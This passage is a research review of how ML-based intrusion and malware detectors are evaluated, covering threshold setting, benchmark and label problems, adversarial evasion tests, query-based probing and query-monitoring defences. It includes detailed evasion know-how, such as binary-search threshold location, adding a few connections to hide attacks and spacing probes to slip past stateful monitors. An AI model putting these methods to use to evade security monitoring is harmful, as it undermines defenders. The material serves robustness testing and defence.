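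Moon and colleagues showed this effect with one trained model on CADETS. When they set the threshold using all 111,331 validation nodes, the model raised 2 false alarms. They then reset the threshold 100 times, each time using 500 validation nodes drawn at random, and kept the model and its test scores the same. The median number of false alarms rose to 464, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869. For the roughly 281,500 benign nodes in the test, the formula predicts an average of about 2.5 false alarms with the full validation set and 562 with 500 nodes. The spread across draws shows that a particular threshold can do much better or worse than the average.

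Exchangeability fails when the test period differs from the validation period, for instance because people install new software. On CLEARSCOPE, the validation data for one model contained only 70 network connections. The model later raised 10,340 false alarms, 8,496 of them for connections absent from training. A longer test period can also break exchangeability, because a node's score is its highest over the period, and more time gives it more chances to score highly.

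A developer can choose the false-positive rate by using the $k$-th highest validation score as the threshold, which gives a rate of $k/(N+1)$ under the same assumptions. The Android detector *Name2Pkg* set its threshold in much the same way. Always using the maximum also reduces recall, since adding validation data can raise the threshold but never lower it.

Precision can change greatly with the threshold alone. In one test of Kairos, a fixed threshold of 100 produced four correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 80%. With the same model and scores, lowering the threshold to 5.037, the highest benign validation score, produced the same four correct alarms and 38 false ones, reducing precision to under 10%.

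### A list of names matches the learned detectors

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, by Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, applies one protocol to every detector, which removes several of these problems. It uses four DARPA datasets labelled by the same procedure and leaves out processes whose part in the attack is uncertain. All test data come from after the training and validation periods, and each learned detector is trained five times.

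The comparison includes the allowlist of program names and paths described earlier. The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both are high.

| Dataset | Allowlist precision | Allowlist recall | Allowlist F1 | Best learned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 42.9% | 1% | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FIVEDIRECTIONS | 0.3% | 4% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
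| TRACE | 5.7% | 82% | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 17.7% | 60% | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets. This means little on CADETS and FIVEDIRECTIONS, where every method missed nearly all of the malicious processes. On TRACE, the allowlist found most of the malicious processes and the learned detectors found almost none, but the allowlist raised about 16 false alarms for each correct one. The allowlist also had the best F1 on both computers in a separate Windows dataset.

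The learned detectors may still be useful despite these results. F1 falls with every malicious process a detector misses, but Velox did well on CADETS by other measures, with 88% precision and an ADP of 0.870. It could alert an analyst to an attack but not show how far the attack had spread. The comparison also covers only one threshold for each detector, because an allowlist produces no ranking.

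On THEIA, Theseus, a neural network that Guerra and colleagues built for the study, ranked processes much better than its F1 at the original threshold suggested. Its average precision, which measures how well a detector puts malicious processes at the top of its ranking, was 0.551, compared with 0.088 for the next best detector. Lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value raised Theseus's F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, compared with 0.273 for the allowlist. Its false-positive rate was still only 0.03%, compared with the allowlist's 0.24%. The researchers tried different thresholds on the test data, so the result shows that the scores contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a developer would have found the right threshold.

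Guerra and colleagues suggest that THEIA is different because its records contain more detail about each event. Its descriptive fields, such as file paths and command lines, are 87% complete, compared with 24% to 53% in the other three datasets. CADETS has only 130 distinct command strings for nearly 225,000 processes, which gives a model little to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their attacks and everyday activity, and four datasets are too few to separate these possible causes.

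The researchers' choice of settings also helped Theseus. They left out counts of each node's connections on THEIA, where adding them lowered average precision to 0.312, but included them on the other three datasets. The lower score is still well above those of the other learned detectors.

### Simple models and repeated training

Velox processes one event at a time. It turns the names and paths of the event's two nodes into numbers, and a small neural network predicts the type of event from them. Bilot and colleagues reported in 2025 that this network matched or beat more elaborate systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. They concluded that detection didn't require modelling patterns in the graph.

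Moon and colleagues found a defect in the code that weakens this conclusion. For a node with features $x$ that sends some events in a batch and receives $d$ others, the released program computes

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x + d\,x}{d} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)x$$

when it should return $x$. Receiving one event doubles the features, receiving two multiplies them by 1.5, and receiving many barely changes them. The network therefore gets a clue about how busy each node is, which is information about the graph.

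To isolate the defect's effect, Moon and colleagues gave Velox only the type of each node (process, file or network connection). For each dataset, they trained five pairs of models, each pair from the same starting point, one with the defect and one without. Correcting the defect cut average ADP from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA, so almost all of this version's success had come from the unintended clue.

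The effect on the full version was less consistent. With text features, the corrected models' ADP was 0.376 lower on CADETS but showed no clear change on THEIA. With a different encoding of file paths, corrected Velox reached an ADP of 1.00 on CADETS. A simple model can therefore still do very well on this dataset, although it may be relying on names specific to the recording. Guerra and colleagues also ran Velox through PIDSMaker, so the defect may affect their Velox results too.

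Results also vary greatly when researchers retrain the same detector. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) warn in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* that anyone repeating their experiments is very unlikely to match their results exactly. *GRASP* (2026) reports one set of repeated Velox runs in which ADP averaged 0.36 but ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. Moon and colleagues trained 40 corrected Velox models on CADETS. Four of them raised more than a thousand alarms each, while the others averaged fewer than four.

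Bilot and colleagues based their 2025 claim about simple models on the best ADP from five runs. This shows what the design can achieve, but a company with no labelled attacks cannot tell which of its five models is best. Bilot and colleagues suspect that scores vary between runs because training rewards predicting ordinary events, so only some runs happen to learn features that help detect attacks, but they regard the root cause as an open question.

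### What the audits leave standing

Some comparisons between detectors came out the same whether or not Moon and colleagues used test labels to choose the versions. Orthrus beat Velox on CADETS and lost to it on THEIA in both cases. The scores changed much more than their order. But the winner depends on the dataset, so neither detector is better in general.

Moon and colleagues propose six requirements for future studies:

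- Count an alarm as correct only if the flagged item is itself malicious.
- Report results for a fixed number of top-ranked items.
- Repeat the training and report the spread.
- Choose models and thresholds without test labels.
- Train on data from before the test period.
- Publish the scores.

Their own study only partly meets the last three. For example, they used some settings from PIDSMaker without knowing how its developers chose them.

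No audit has settled which labels are right. ThreaTrace's list for CADETS is almost 280 times as long as Orthrus's, and strict counting gives a clear answer only after researchers choose one. Moon and colleagues asked language models to judge 39 cases from a later THEIA recording, and the first two models agreed on 38. However, the models may make the same mistakes, and no human expert reviewed the cases. The labels that Guerra and colleagues used follow the successful path of each attack, so they can omit failed break-in attempts that a good detector should flag.

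The datasets may also make detection look easier than it is. Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found artificial background activity and unusually conspicuous attacks in the DARPA data. The datasets rarely label events that are unusual but harmless, such as software updates, so researchers can't easily tell how many false alarms come from such events and how many from other faults in the detector.

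## How is resistance to an attacker tested?

The detection scores in the previous section come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector. In a resistance test, the tester plays the attacker, alters malicious activity within stated limits to evade the detector, and counts how many of the original detections remain.

Researchers often don't test resistance to an attacker. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), an evaluation of provenance-based detectors on one organisation's records, leaves out attackers who manipulate their activity to look less suspicious. The researchers did find real intruders who avoided detection in another way, by stealing information slowly over a long period.

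### What a test must specify

A detector can withstand one kind of attack and fail against another, so a claim that it is robust means little unless the tester says what the attacker wants. The attacker may aim to evade detection, poison the training data, or trigger so many false alarms that analysts overlook the real ones.

The tester must also state what the attacker knows and can do:

- **Knowledge** ranges from white-box to black-box. In between are attackers who train a substitute detector on similar data and practise on that.
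- **Access** covers where and when the attacker can act, for example on one computer and only after training.
- **Permitted changes** are the alterations the attacker may make, such as adding actions but not removing those the attack needs.
- **Budget** is the number or size of those changes.

Two tests from 2026 show how much these choices can differ. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) tried to hide malicious connections from detectors that treat a network as a graph of computers. Moon and colleagues added events to a recorded attack to see how many alarms would result.

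| | Zhao and Hassan | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide connections the detector had flagged | Increase the number of alarms |
| Knowledge | The detector's inner workings | Which processes belong to the attack, and when it happens, but no scores |
| Access | A computer on the network, after training | The monitored computer, after training |
| Permitted changes | Add harmless-looking connections | Add events to the attack's processes and to files |
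| Budget | 2 to 50 connections per target | 1,000 or 5,000 events per attack |

### Changes that a real program can make

The easiest test to run takes place in feature space, where the tester changes the numbers a detector sees without building a program that would produce them. For an item with features $x$, score $s$ and threshold $t$, the tester looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that avoids an alarm:

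$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) \le t$$

In the toy detector described earlier, program G wrote 9 files and opened 11 connections per minute, which put it 10 units from the centre, (3, 3). The threshold was 2.5 units, so the smallest change needed for G to go undetected is 7.5 units straight towards the centre, to 4.5 files and 5 connections per minute.

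But suppose G needs one connection for each file it writes and two more to receive instructions. At 4.5 files per minute it would need 6.5 connections, so no working version of G has the features (4.5, 5). The nearest point that meets this requirement and raises no alarm is about (3.46, 5.46), which is 7.84 units away. With stricter requirements, there might be no such point.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this difficulty. Let $\varphi$ be the function that computes features from a program $z$. Usually nobody can run $\varphi$ backwards, because different programs can share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no program. An attacker has to apply a transformation $T$ to the program itself, and the result is

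$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ is the side effects. Copying a harmless function into a malicious app, for example, may also bring in all the code that the function depends on, and this extra code may make the app look more suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing an attack on real programs should specify:

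- which transformations the attacker can carry out automatically;
- which behaviour the altered program must preserve, and how to test for it;
- what would make the program look plausible to a person inspecting it;
- which kinds of preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs, the changes must survive.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise argues that attacks on real programs, under all these constraints, accurately represent the threat.

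A feature-space test can still be informative, because it errs in the attacker's favour. If an attacker who can set every feature freely needs a very large change to evade detection, a real attacker needs one at least as large. A small minimum change is harder to interpret, because a real attacker may not be able to make it.

Zhao and Hassan's results for GIDS-Lite, a deliberately simple network detector they built as a baseline, show why. They calculated the exact smallest change that would hide each malicious connection the detector had flagged, measuring every feature in standard deviations. The median was 1.8 units on the CI-2017 dataset and 1.9 on OpTC. Allowing changes of up to two units cut recall by 78 percentage points on CI-2017 and by 60 on OpTC.

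However, many of those features are fixed random numbers that identify the two computers, and slightly altered numbers don't identify any computer. When Zhao and Hassan allowed changes only to the features that describe the pair's past connections, the median rose to 7.7 on CI-2017 and 4.7 on OpTC. On a third dataset, Campus, 98% of the flagged connections became impossible to hide with any budget. These figures may still understate the difficulty, because an attacker might not be able to produce every combination of past connections.

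### Checking that the attack still works

Altered malware evades a detector only if it still does harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count the altered program as equivalent if it matches the original on every test in a chosen set. This can miss differences in behavior that the tests don't cover.

Much of the research on attacks against Android malware classifiers has only weakly tested whether the altered malware still works. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks. Some researchers had checked only that they could repackage the altered app. Most had also installed it, often with just a few samples, and some had launched it and pressed buttons at random. An app can pass all of these checks after its malicious part has stopped working, because that part often runs invisibly in the background.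 Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how often attacks succeed.

The researchers' check runs the original and the altered app and compares both their execution logs and the calls they make to Android. None of the ten earlier studies had compared such calls. The comparison gives much stronger evidence that the altered malware still works, although it can't cover behaviour that neither run triggers. The classifiers in this research were supervised, but tests of anomaly detectors need the same check because they must also show that the malware still works.

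Tests of anomaly detectors are also particularly prone to counting harmless activity as a successful attack, because the surest way to make an attack look normal is to turn it into normal activity. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who cuts off a town's water by closing valves. An algorithm searching for a way past the detector may open the valves again. The detector then raises no alarm, and a careless tester counts a successful evasion even though the water is flowing.

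An altered sample may evade detection because it has become harmless. To check for this, the tester trains several additional models on the same data. If all of them classify the sample as normal, the tester assumes it is harmless and discards it. In a test that used this method on two neural networks that monitor a simulated chemical plant, hiding an attack from one network took a change equal to 60% of the original sample's size, compared with 111% for the other.

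This method can make the detector look more robust than it is, because if all the models make the same mistake, the tester will discard attacks that would have done real damage. With software, it is safer to run the altered program and see what it does.

### Measuring the damage

The basic test compares recall before and after the attack at the same threshold. The tester has to set the threshold beforehand using data the attacker hasn't touched, because tuning it on the test items would inflate the score here too.

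The attack success rate shows how quickly protection fails as the attacker's budget $K$ grows:

$$\text{ASR}(K) = \frac{\text{flagged items that the attacker can hide with at most } K \text{ changes}}{\text{items flagged before the attack}}$$

If the items that the detector missed originally stay missed, a clean recall of $r$ falls to $r\,(1-\text{ASR}(K))$.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each flag 80 of the same 100 malicious items. They perform equally well on clean data.

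| Changes allowed | A: items hidden | A: recall | B: items hidden | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 60 of 80 | 20% | 4 of 80 | 76% |
| 5 | 80 of 80 | 0% | 12 of 80 | 68% |
| 20 | 80 of 80 | 0% | 40 of 80 | 40% |
| 50 | 80 of 80 | 0% | 48 of 80 | 32% |

The smallest tested budget for full evasion is 5 changes for A, while B still catches some items at 50. This number is easy to compare, but the whole curve is more informative because a single item can change the number greatly. If A had still caught one item at every tested budget, its budget for full evasion would also have been above 50, even though A would have been almost useless from 5 changes onwards.

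An attack's success rate should be calculated only over the malicious items that the detector flagged before the attack. If a detector already misses 95 of 100 malicious items, counting those misses as evasions would attribute the detector's own failures to the attack. But a poor detector leaves few items to attack, so the success rate may be unreliable or impossible to calculate. The tester should therefore always report clean recall as well, which is the share of malicious items the detector flags when there is no attack.

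Testers also need to count false alarms before and after the attack. A detector that flags everything is impossible to evade, so a low attack success rate means little unless the false-positive rate is tolerable. The count after the attack also shows whether the altered activity has triggered many new alarms.

### Two added connections can hide an attack

Zhao and Hassan rebuilt five published network detectors and found that the original papers had tested all five only on clean traffic. They attacked three of the detectors (Argus, Euler and VGRNN) on four datasets.

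These detectors score a connection partly by the other connections around it. An attacker can therefore change a malicious connection's score without altering the connection itself, by adding ordinary-looking connections nearby. The attack uses the detector's calculations to choose the most effective additions, and it succeeds when neither the malicious connection nor the added ones raise an alarm.

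In four of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset, the detector had flagged no malicious connections, so there was nothing to hide. The other eight gave these results:

| Detector and dataset | Flagged before the attack | Hidden with 2 additions | Hidden with 10 | Hidden with 50 | Smallest tested budget for full evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
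| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 31.7% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 14.2% | 97.7% | 100% | 20 |
| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% | not reached |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reached |

The results on LANL, a dataset of login records, come from hundreds of connections and leave little doubt that this attack defeats all three detectors there. The evidence for VGRNN on CI-2017 is much weaker, because the detector had flagged only 3 of 119 malicious connections, so the attack was tried on only those three. It succeeded each time, but an attack with a true success rate of only 37% would do the same about 5% of the time.

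The attack did not reduce Argus's performance on CI-2017, but its average precision there was only 0.002 before any attack, so an attacker had little reason to evade it. In VGRNN's test on OpTC, Zhao and Hassan left out another 126 malicious connections because the attack found no connection it could add. If VGRNN had flagged those too and they had been counted as failed attacks, the success rate with 50 added connections would have been about 41% instead of 93.8%.

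An attacker could easily add a few harmless connections from a computer they already control, because these would not stand out among millions. Choosing which connections to add is harder, since the attack needs full knowledge of the detector. The budgets in the table therefore show how few additions can be enough for a white-box attacker to evade detection. An attacker with less knowledge would have to practise on a substitute detector, and Zhao and Hassan cite an earlier black-box evasion on LANL as a sign that this can work.

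They couldn't apply the attack to the other two detectors, Pikachu and Anomal-E, because the released versions offer no suitable way to guide it. They rightly don't treat this as evidence of robustness. GIDS-Lite escaped the attack for a similar reason, but it was vulnerable to changes in its features.

These numbers may not apply to detectors that watch programs. Zhao and Hassan cite earlier findings by Bilot and colleagues that provenance-based detectors keep some of their robustness when an attacker alters the graph. Those detectors can use descriptive details such as file paths, whereas these network detectors rely mostly on traffic that an attacker can generate. The clean scores did not predict which network detectors would fail, and that more general lesson does apply to detectors that watch programs.

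### More alarms without better detection

Moon and colleagues tested a different kind of damage by padding a recorded attack on the THEIA computer with extra events, in five random variations. They used ten corrected versions of Velox, the simple provenance-based detector described earlier, and raised an alarm when at least four flagged the same node. They set the thresholds on clean data before adding the events.

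With 5,000 added events per attack, the average number of false alarms rose from 36 to 3,447. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector's scores could increase an analyst's workload almost a hundredfold. False alarms could also use up a daily limit, as they did in the THEIA replay described earlier.

The padding could make detection look better at the same time. Velox gives each node $v$ the highest score of any event $e$ that involves it:

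$$S(v) = \max_{e \,\ni\, v} \ell(e)$$

Suppose the threshold is 5 and a malicious process has one harmful event, which scores 3. The detector misses the process. Padding then adds an odd but harmless event that scores 7, and the detector flags the process. Because the process is on the list of malicious nodes, the tester records a correct detection, even though the harmful event still scores only 3.

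Such an alarm might be useful, since an analyst who investigates the process could find the attack. But it doesn't show that the detector can recognise the attack without the padding. Moon and colleagues therefore separate the original events from the added ones. They also warn against listing the added nodes as targets, because the detector would then get credit for finding the tester's own additions.

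The experiment is weak evidence about evasion. The corrected Velox scores each event by the two nodes it connects, so adding events shouldn't lower the scores of the original ones, and a node's highest score can't fall. A detector that averages the scores of a node's events would respond differently. Moon and colleagues also edited a recording rather than running the padded attack on a live computer, so they haven't shown that an attacker could produce exactly these events in practice.

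### Imitating normal behaviour is different from falsifying logs

All of these tests assume that the logs are accurate. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors treat time and evidence, distinguishes an attacker's power over behaviour from power over the records of that behaviour. An attacker who disguises an attack as routine administration leaves an accurate log of what they did, but if they delete an entry, even a perfect detector would be working from a false record.

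Heinzl and Nissl describe four kinds of power over records, which can overlap:

| What the attacker can do | What it means for the detector |
|---|---|
| Change details stored with a file, such as its date | A trusted log of system activity may still record the change |
| Delete or delay individual log entries | Events may be missing or arrive too late |
| Control one computer or its logging program | Records from that source may be false |
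| Control every source of records | The records alone can't reveal an event that none of them shows |

One review examined 38 papers on detectors, published when provenance graphs were becoming common. In 28 of them, the researchers trust the system that captures or stores the records, or declare tampering out of scope. The researchers do not say in any of the 38 papers which of the detector's conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged.

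A study can reasonably assume that the logs are trustworthy, but its results then depend on that assumption. A detector that withstands every imitation of normal behaviour may fail once an intruder controls the logging program. Tamper-evident logging can reveal changes to stored entries if the hardware protecting it is trustworthy. It can't restore events that the system lost before storing them, and it doesn't help against mimicry, because the entries are true.

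### Old attacks are an easier test than adaptive ones

Several recent papers test a new detector by replaying an attack that other researchers designed. *ProvAgent* (2026) uses a public mimicry attack that had worked against older provenance-based detectors and reports stable performance on CADETS. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reproduces the same attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added edges and reports only a modest fall in a combined measure of correct and incorrect decisions.

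Such results show that a detector resists one known attack, which is worth knowing because real attackers also reuse methods. But they can't show how it would fare against somebody who has studied it. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that the rules of the test permit, $\mathcal{A}_0$ the few that the researchers replay, and $R(a)$ the recall that remains after attack $a$. Then

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_0} R(a)$$

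The lowest recall measured under the replayed attacks is at least as high as recall would be under the worst permitted attack. It is probably much higher when the old attack targets a weakness that the new detector doesn't have. The replayed attack makes a malicious node's surroundings look more like a benign node's, but *ProvAgent* learns which behaviour is normal for each kind of program. The paper explains that a program looks more suspicious when an attacker adds behaviour that doesn't fit it. An adaptive attacker would read that explanation and add only behaviour that fits. The replayed attack is older than the detector, so nobody could have designed it to do this.

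*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* also leaves open how hard its detector is to evade. The detector combines votes from seven components and raises an alarm when at least four vote for one. In each of the six correct detections that the paper traces in detail, five components voted for an alarm, so an attacker could have avoided detection by changing two votes. That might be difficult, but replaying an attack that wasn't designed to change the votes can't show how difficult.

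Zhao and Hassan also used a published attack, but they had it use each detector's own scoring to choose the most effective additions for every target. This is a far more demanding test than adding a fixed set of edges. An adaptive attack that succeeds proves that a weakness exists within the stated rules, but one that fails proves much less, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded. Researchers who report a failure should therefore also describe which attacks they tried and how much effort they put into them.

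## How much can an attacker learn by probing the detector?

A black-box attacker can send items to a detector, see which ones raise an alarm, and use the answers to find a version of the attack that passes. Each answer is yes or no, so it gives the attacker at most one bit of information. A detector's resistance to probing therefore depends on how many bits the attacker needs and how hard each bit is to get.

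### Ten answers can locate a threshold

Take a detector with one feature that runs from 0 to 1 and an alarm above some unknown value. Testing the midpoint tells the attacker which half contains the threshold, and testing the midpoint of that half narrows the range again. Shrinking an interval of width $w$ to width $\eta$ takes

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{w}{\eta} \right\rceil$$

answers. Ten answers narrow the unit interval to 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth.

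With more features, the same search works along the line between an item that raises an alarm and one that passes. In the toy detector, program G at (9, 11) raises an alarm and program F at (4, 2) passes. The line between them is 10.3 units long, so with ten answers the attacker can locate the boundary on it to within about 0.01 units. The crossing point is 7.81 units from G, about 4% farther than the smallest change that could hide G, which is 7.5 units. The attacker finds this point without learning the detector's centre or radius.

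### A cheap evasion is easier to find than the whole boundary

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this search into a formal problem. The attacker starts with the item they would most like to use, $x^A$, and one item known to pass. Changing feature $i$ by one unit costs $a_i$, so the cost of using $x$ instead of $x^A$ is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|$$

The attacker wants an item that passes the detector with a cost at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum. The search counts as efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features $n$, like $n^2$ or $n^5$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$.

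For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, the search for an evasion is efficient when the features are continuous. With yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But if all changes are equally hard to make, the attacker can still efficiently find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Some detectors do resist this kind of search. If only two of the $2^n$ possible items pass and the attacker knows the one that is harder to make, they can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

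An attack that is efficient in theory can still take many queries. Lowd and Meek attacked two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The easier filter took a median of about 10,000 queries when the attacker used 1,000 common words, and the attack typically came within 11% of the minimum number of word changes. The harder filter took a median of 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found even one word that changed the filter's decision.

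### Convex regions and the cost of a change

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors whose normal region or alarm region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The results cover a centre-and-radius detector, because its normal region is convex. If a detector has several separate clusters of normal software, its normal region isn't convex, so the results apply only if its alarm region is.

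The number of queries an attacker needs depends on which region is convex and how the attacker measures cost. The last column gives an example with 100 features and an evasion within 10% of the minimum cost.

| Convex region | Cost measure | Growth with $n$ | Queries for 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Sum of the changes to each feature | Roughly $n$ | At most 1,400 |
| Alarm | Straight-line distance | Exponential | More than $10^{37}$ in the worst case |
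| Normal | Either | About $n^5$ | On the order of $10^{10}$ |

The figure of 1,400 is for an attacker who initially knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000. The $n^5$ figure leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the method behind it has a small chance of failing.

The first two rows differ because of geometry. Under the sum of changes, all items within a given cost of $x^A$ form a diamond with $2n$ corners, and each corner changes a single feature. If every corner raises an alarm and the alarm region is convex, everything inside the diamond raises one too. At most $2n$ answers therefore settle whether such a cheap evasion exists, and a halving search over the cost does the rest. Under straight-line distance the diamond becomes a sphere, which has no corners. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method then needs, in the worst case, at least

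$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries. Even an attacker content with twice the minimum cost would need about 1.3 million for 100 features.

A convex normal region can touch the diamond between two corners, so testing the corners is not enough. The method for this case samples the normal region at random and repeatedly cuts away a part that can't contain a lower-cost item. It works for both cost measures, so an attacker can evade centre-and-radius detectors with a polynomial number of queries. Ten billion queries is hardly practical, but that bound covers every convex region. An attacker who knows that the region is a perfect sphere needs only $n+1$ suitably placed boundary points to determine it, and can locate each point approximately with about ten queries.

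Reconstructing the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker needs only one item that passes the detector with little change to the original malware. The search can stop once the same item would do this under every boundary that fits the answers so far, even if many such boundaries remain.

### Real detectors give away less

The theory assumes the attacker can test any point in feature space and always see a correct answer. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may see only some answers, may not know all the features, and must send real objects such as emails. The attacker can't use the crossing point found for program G, at about 5.2 files and 4.2 connections per minute, because G needs more connections than files to work.

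The defender isn't always better off when the attacker can make fewer versions of a program. If the attacker can make only eight, each more disguised than the one before, and knows that the eighth passes, three queries to the detector are enough to find the least disguised one that passes.

Many detectors never show their answers to the people they monitor. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise a published attack on a detector of suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse had full knowledge of the model, though in a real hospital the IT staff would run it. In a version where the attacker knew less, they still saw 30% of a week's accesses, or about 24,700, while a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140.

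An attacker may still get hints. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) assumes an attacker who infers the decisions of an intrusion detector from signs such as slower responses. Such hints are sometimes wrong. If a fraction $e$ of the answers are wrong at random, each carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. At 10% wrong, that is 0.53 bits, so learning ten bits takes at least 19 answers on average instead of ten. At 30% wrong, it takes about 84, and at 50% the answers are worthless.

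Failed probes can also expose the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore charge separately for queries that raise an alarm:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

The halving search raises about five alarms in ten probes. Moving up from the safe side in steps of 0.001 raises only one alarm but may take 1,000 probes. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same trade-off on image classifiers, where existing attacks had at least half their queries flagged. Their own attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some of these attacks sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that unflagged queries should count too, since stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged.

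When most of a detector's alarms are false, an analyst may well dismiss the one that an attacker's probe triggers. *PubDef* (2023) excludes probing from its threat model and considers this especially suitable for malware detection, on the grounds that the defender catches a failed attempt immediately. That assumption is too optimistic for most anomaly detectors.

An attacker may also need fairly few probes in practice. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025), an attack on one network detector reached on average 36% of its eventual success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. According to the paper, this volume is too low to trigger the scan alarms of mainstream products.

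Defenders can force attackers to make more queries by retraining the detector. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked a malware classifier and retrained it on the versions that had evaded detection. The average number of queries per successful evasion rose up to 100-fold, and the evasion rate fell to between 0% and 1.89%. However, the same attack program supplied the training examples and ran the final test, so a different attacker might do better. The method also needs labelled malware, which an anomaly detector doesn't use.

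### Studying a substitute instead

An attacker can avoid most of these problems by training a substitute model on similar data and developing the evasion against it. This leaves no trace of queries on the target, as *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) points out, so the finished attack may be the attacker's first contact with the target.

An attack's success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) lists three things to match: the type of model, the training data and the program that extracts the features. However, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), substitutes trained on the target's own data did not always produce the strongest attacks.

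When a detector learns what is normal at one site, its training data is probably the hardest part for an attacker to match, because normal behaviour can differ greatly between sites, as Forrest and colleagues found. A detector that a vendor trains once and ships to every customer lacks this protection, because an attacker can buy a copy and probe it in private.

Some attackers use queries to build the substitute model. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of scanned emails. Outside researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a substitute on them. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky did much the same with their own malware detector in an authorised test, using only its yes-or-no answers. Such queries can be ordinary, unrelated files, so they needn't look like repeated attempts to disguise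 one program.

### Watching the stream of queries

An attacker searching directly for an evasion usually sends many slightly different versions of one item. A stateful defence keeps a history of queries and checks it for this pattern. Eykholt and colleagues tested simple versions of this defence on an image classifier, with a memory of 50 queries. One monitor, Blacklight, stopped 87 of 100 black-box attacks, after an average of 22 queries. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of unrelated images between probing rounds, Blacklight stopped only 67. With longer gaps, nearly every attack succeeded because the earlier probes had dropped out of memory. However, the attacker had to send many more queries and guess how long the memory was.

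Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, designed a monitor for malware classifiers that run on a remote server. It is itself a kind of anomaly detector, applied to queries. It stores up to 10,000 of them from all users together, so spreading an attack across several accounts doesn't hide it. Each new query gets scores for four kinds of signal:

- **Distance:** how few features differ between this query and the most similar earlier one.
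- **Shared features:** how many features it has in common with an earlier query. Disguised malware must keep the parts that do the harm, even if the attacker adds a lot of other code.
- **Number of features:** whether the program has unusually many, which may mean that the attacker has copied in harmless ones.
- **Autoencoder error:** how badly a network trained on legitimate queries rebuilds this one.

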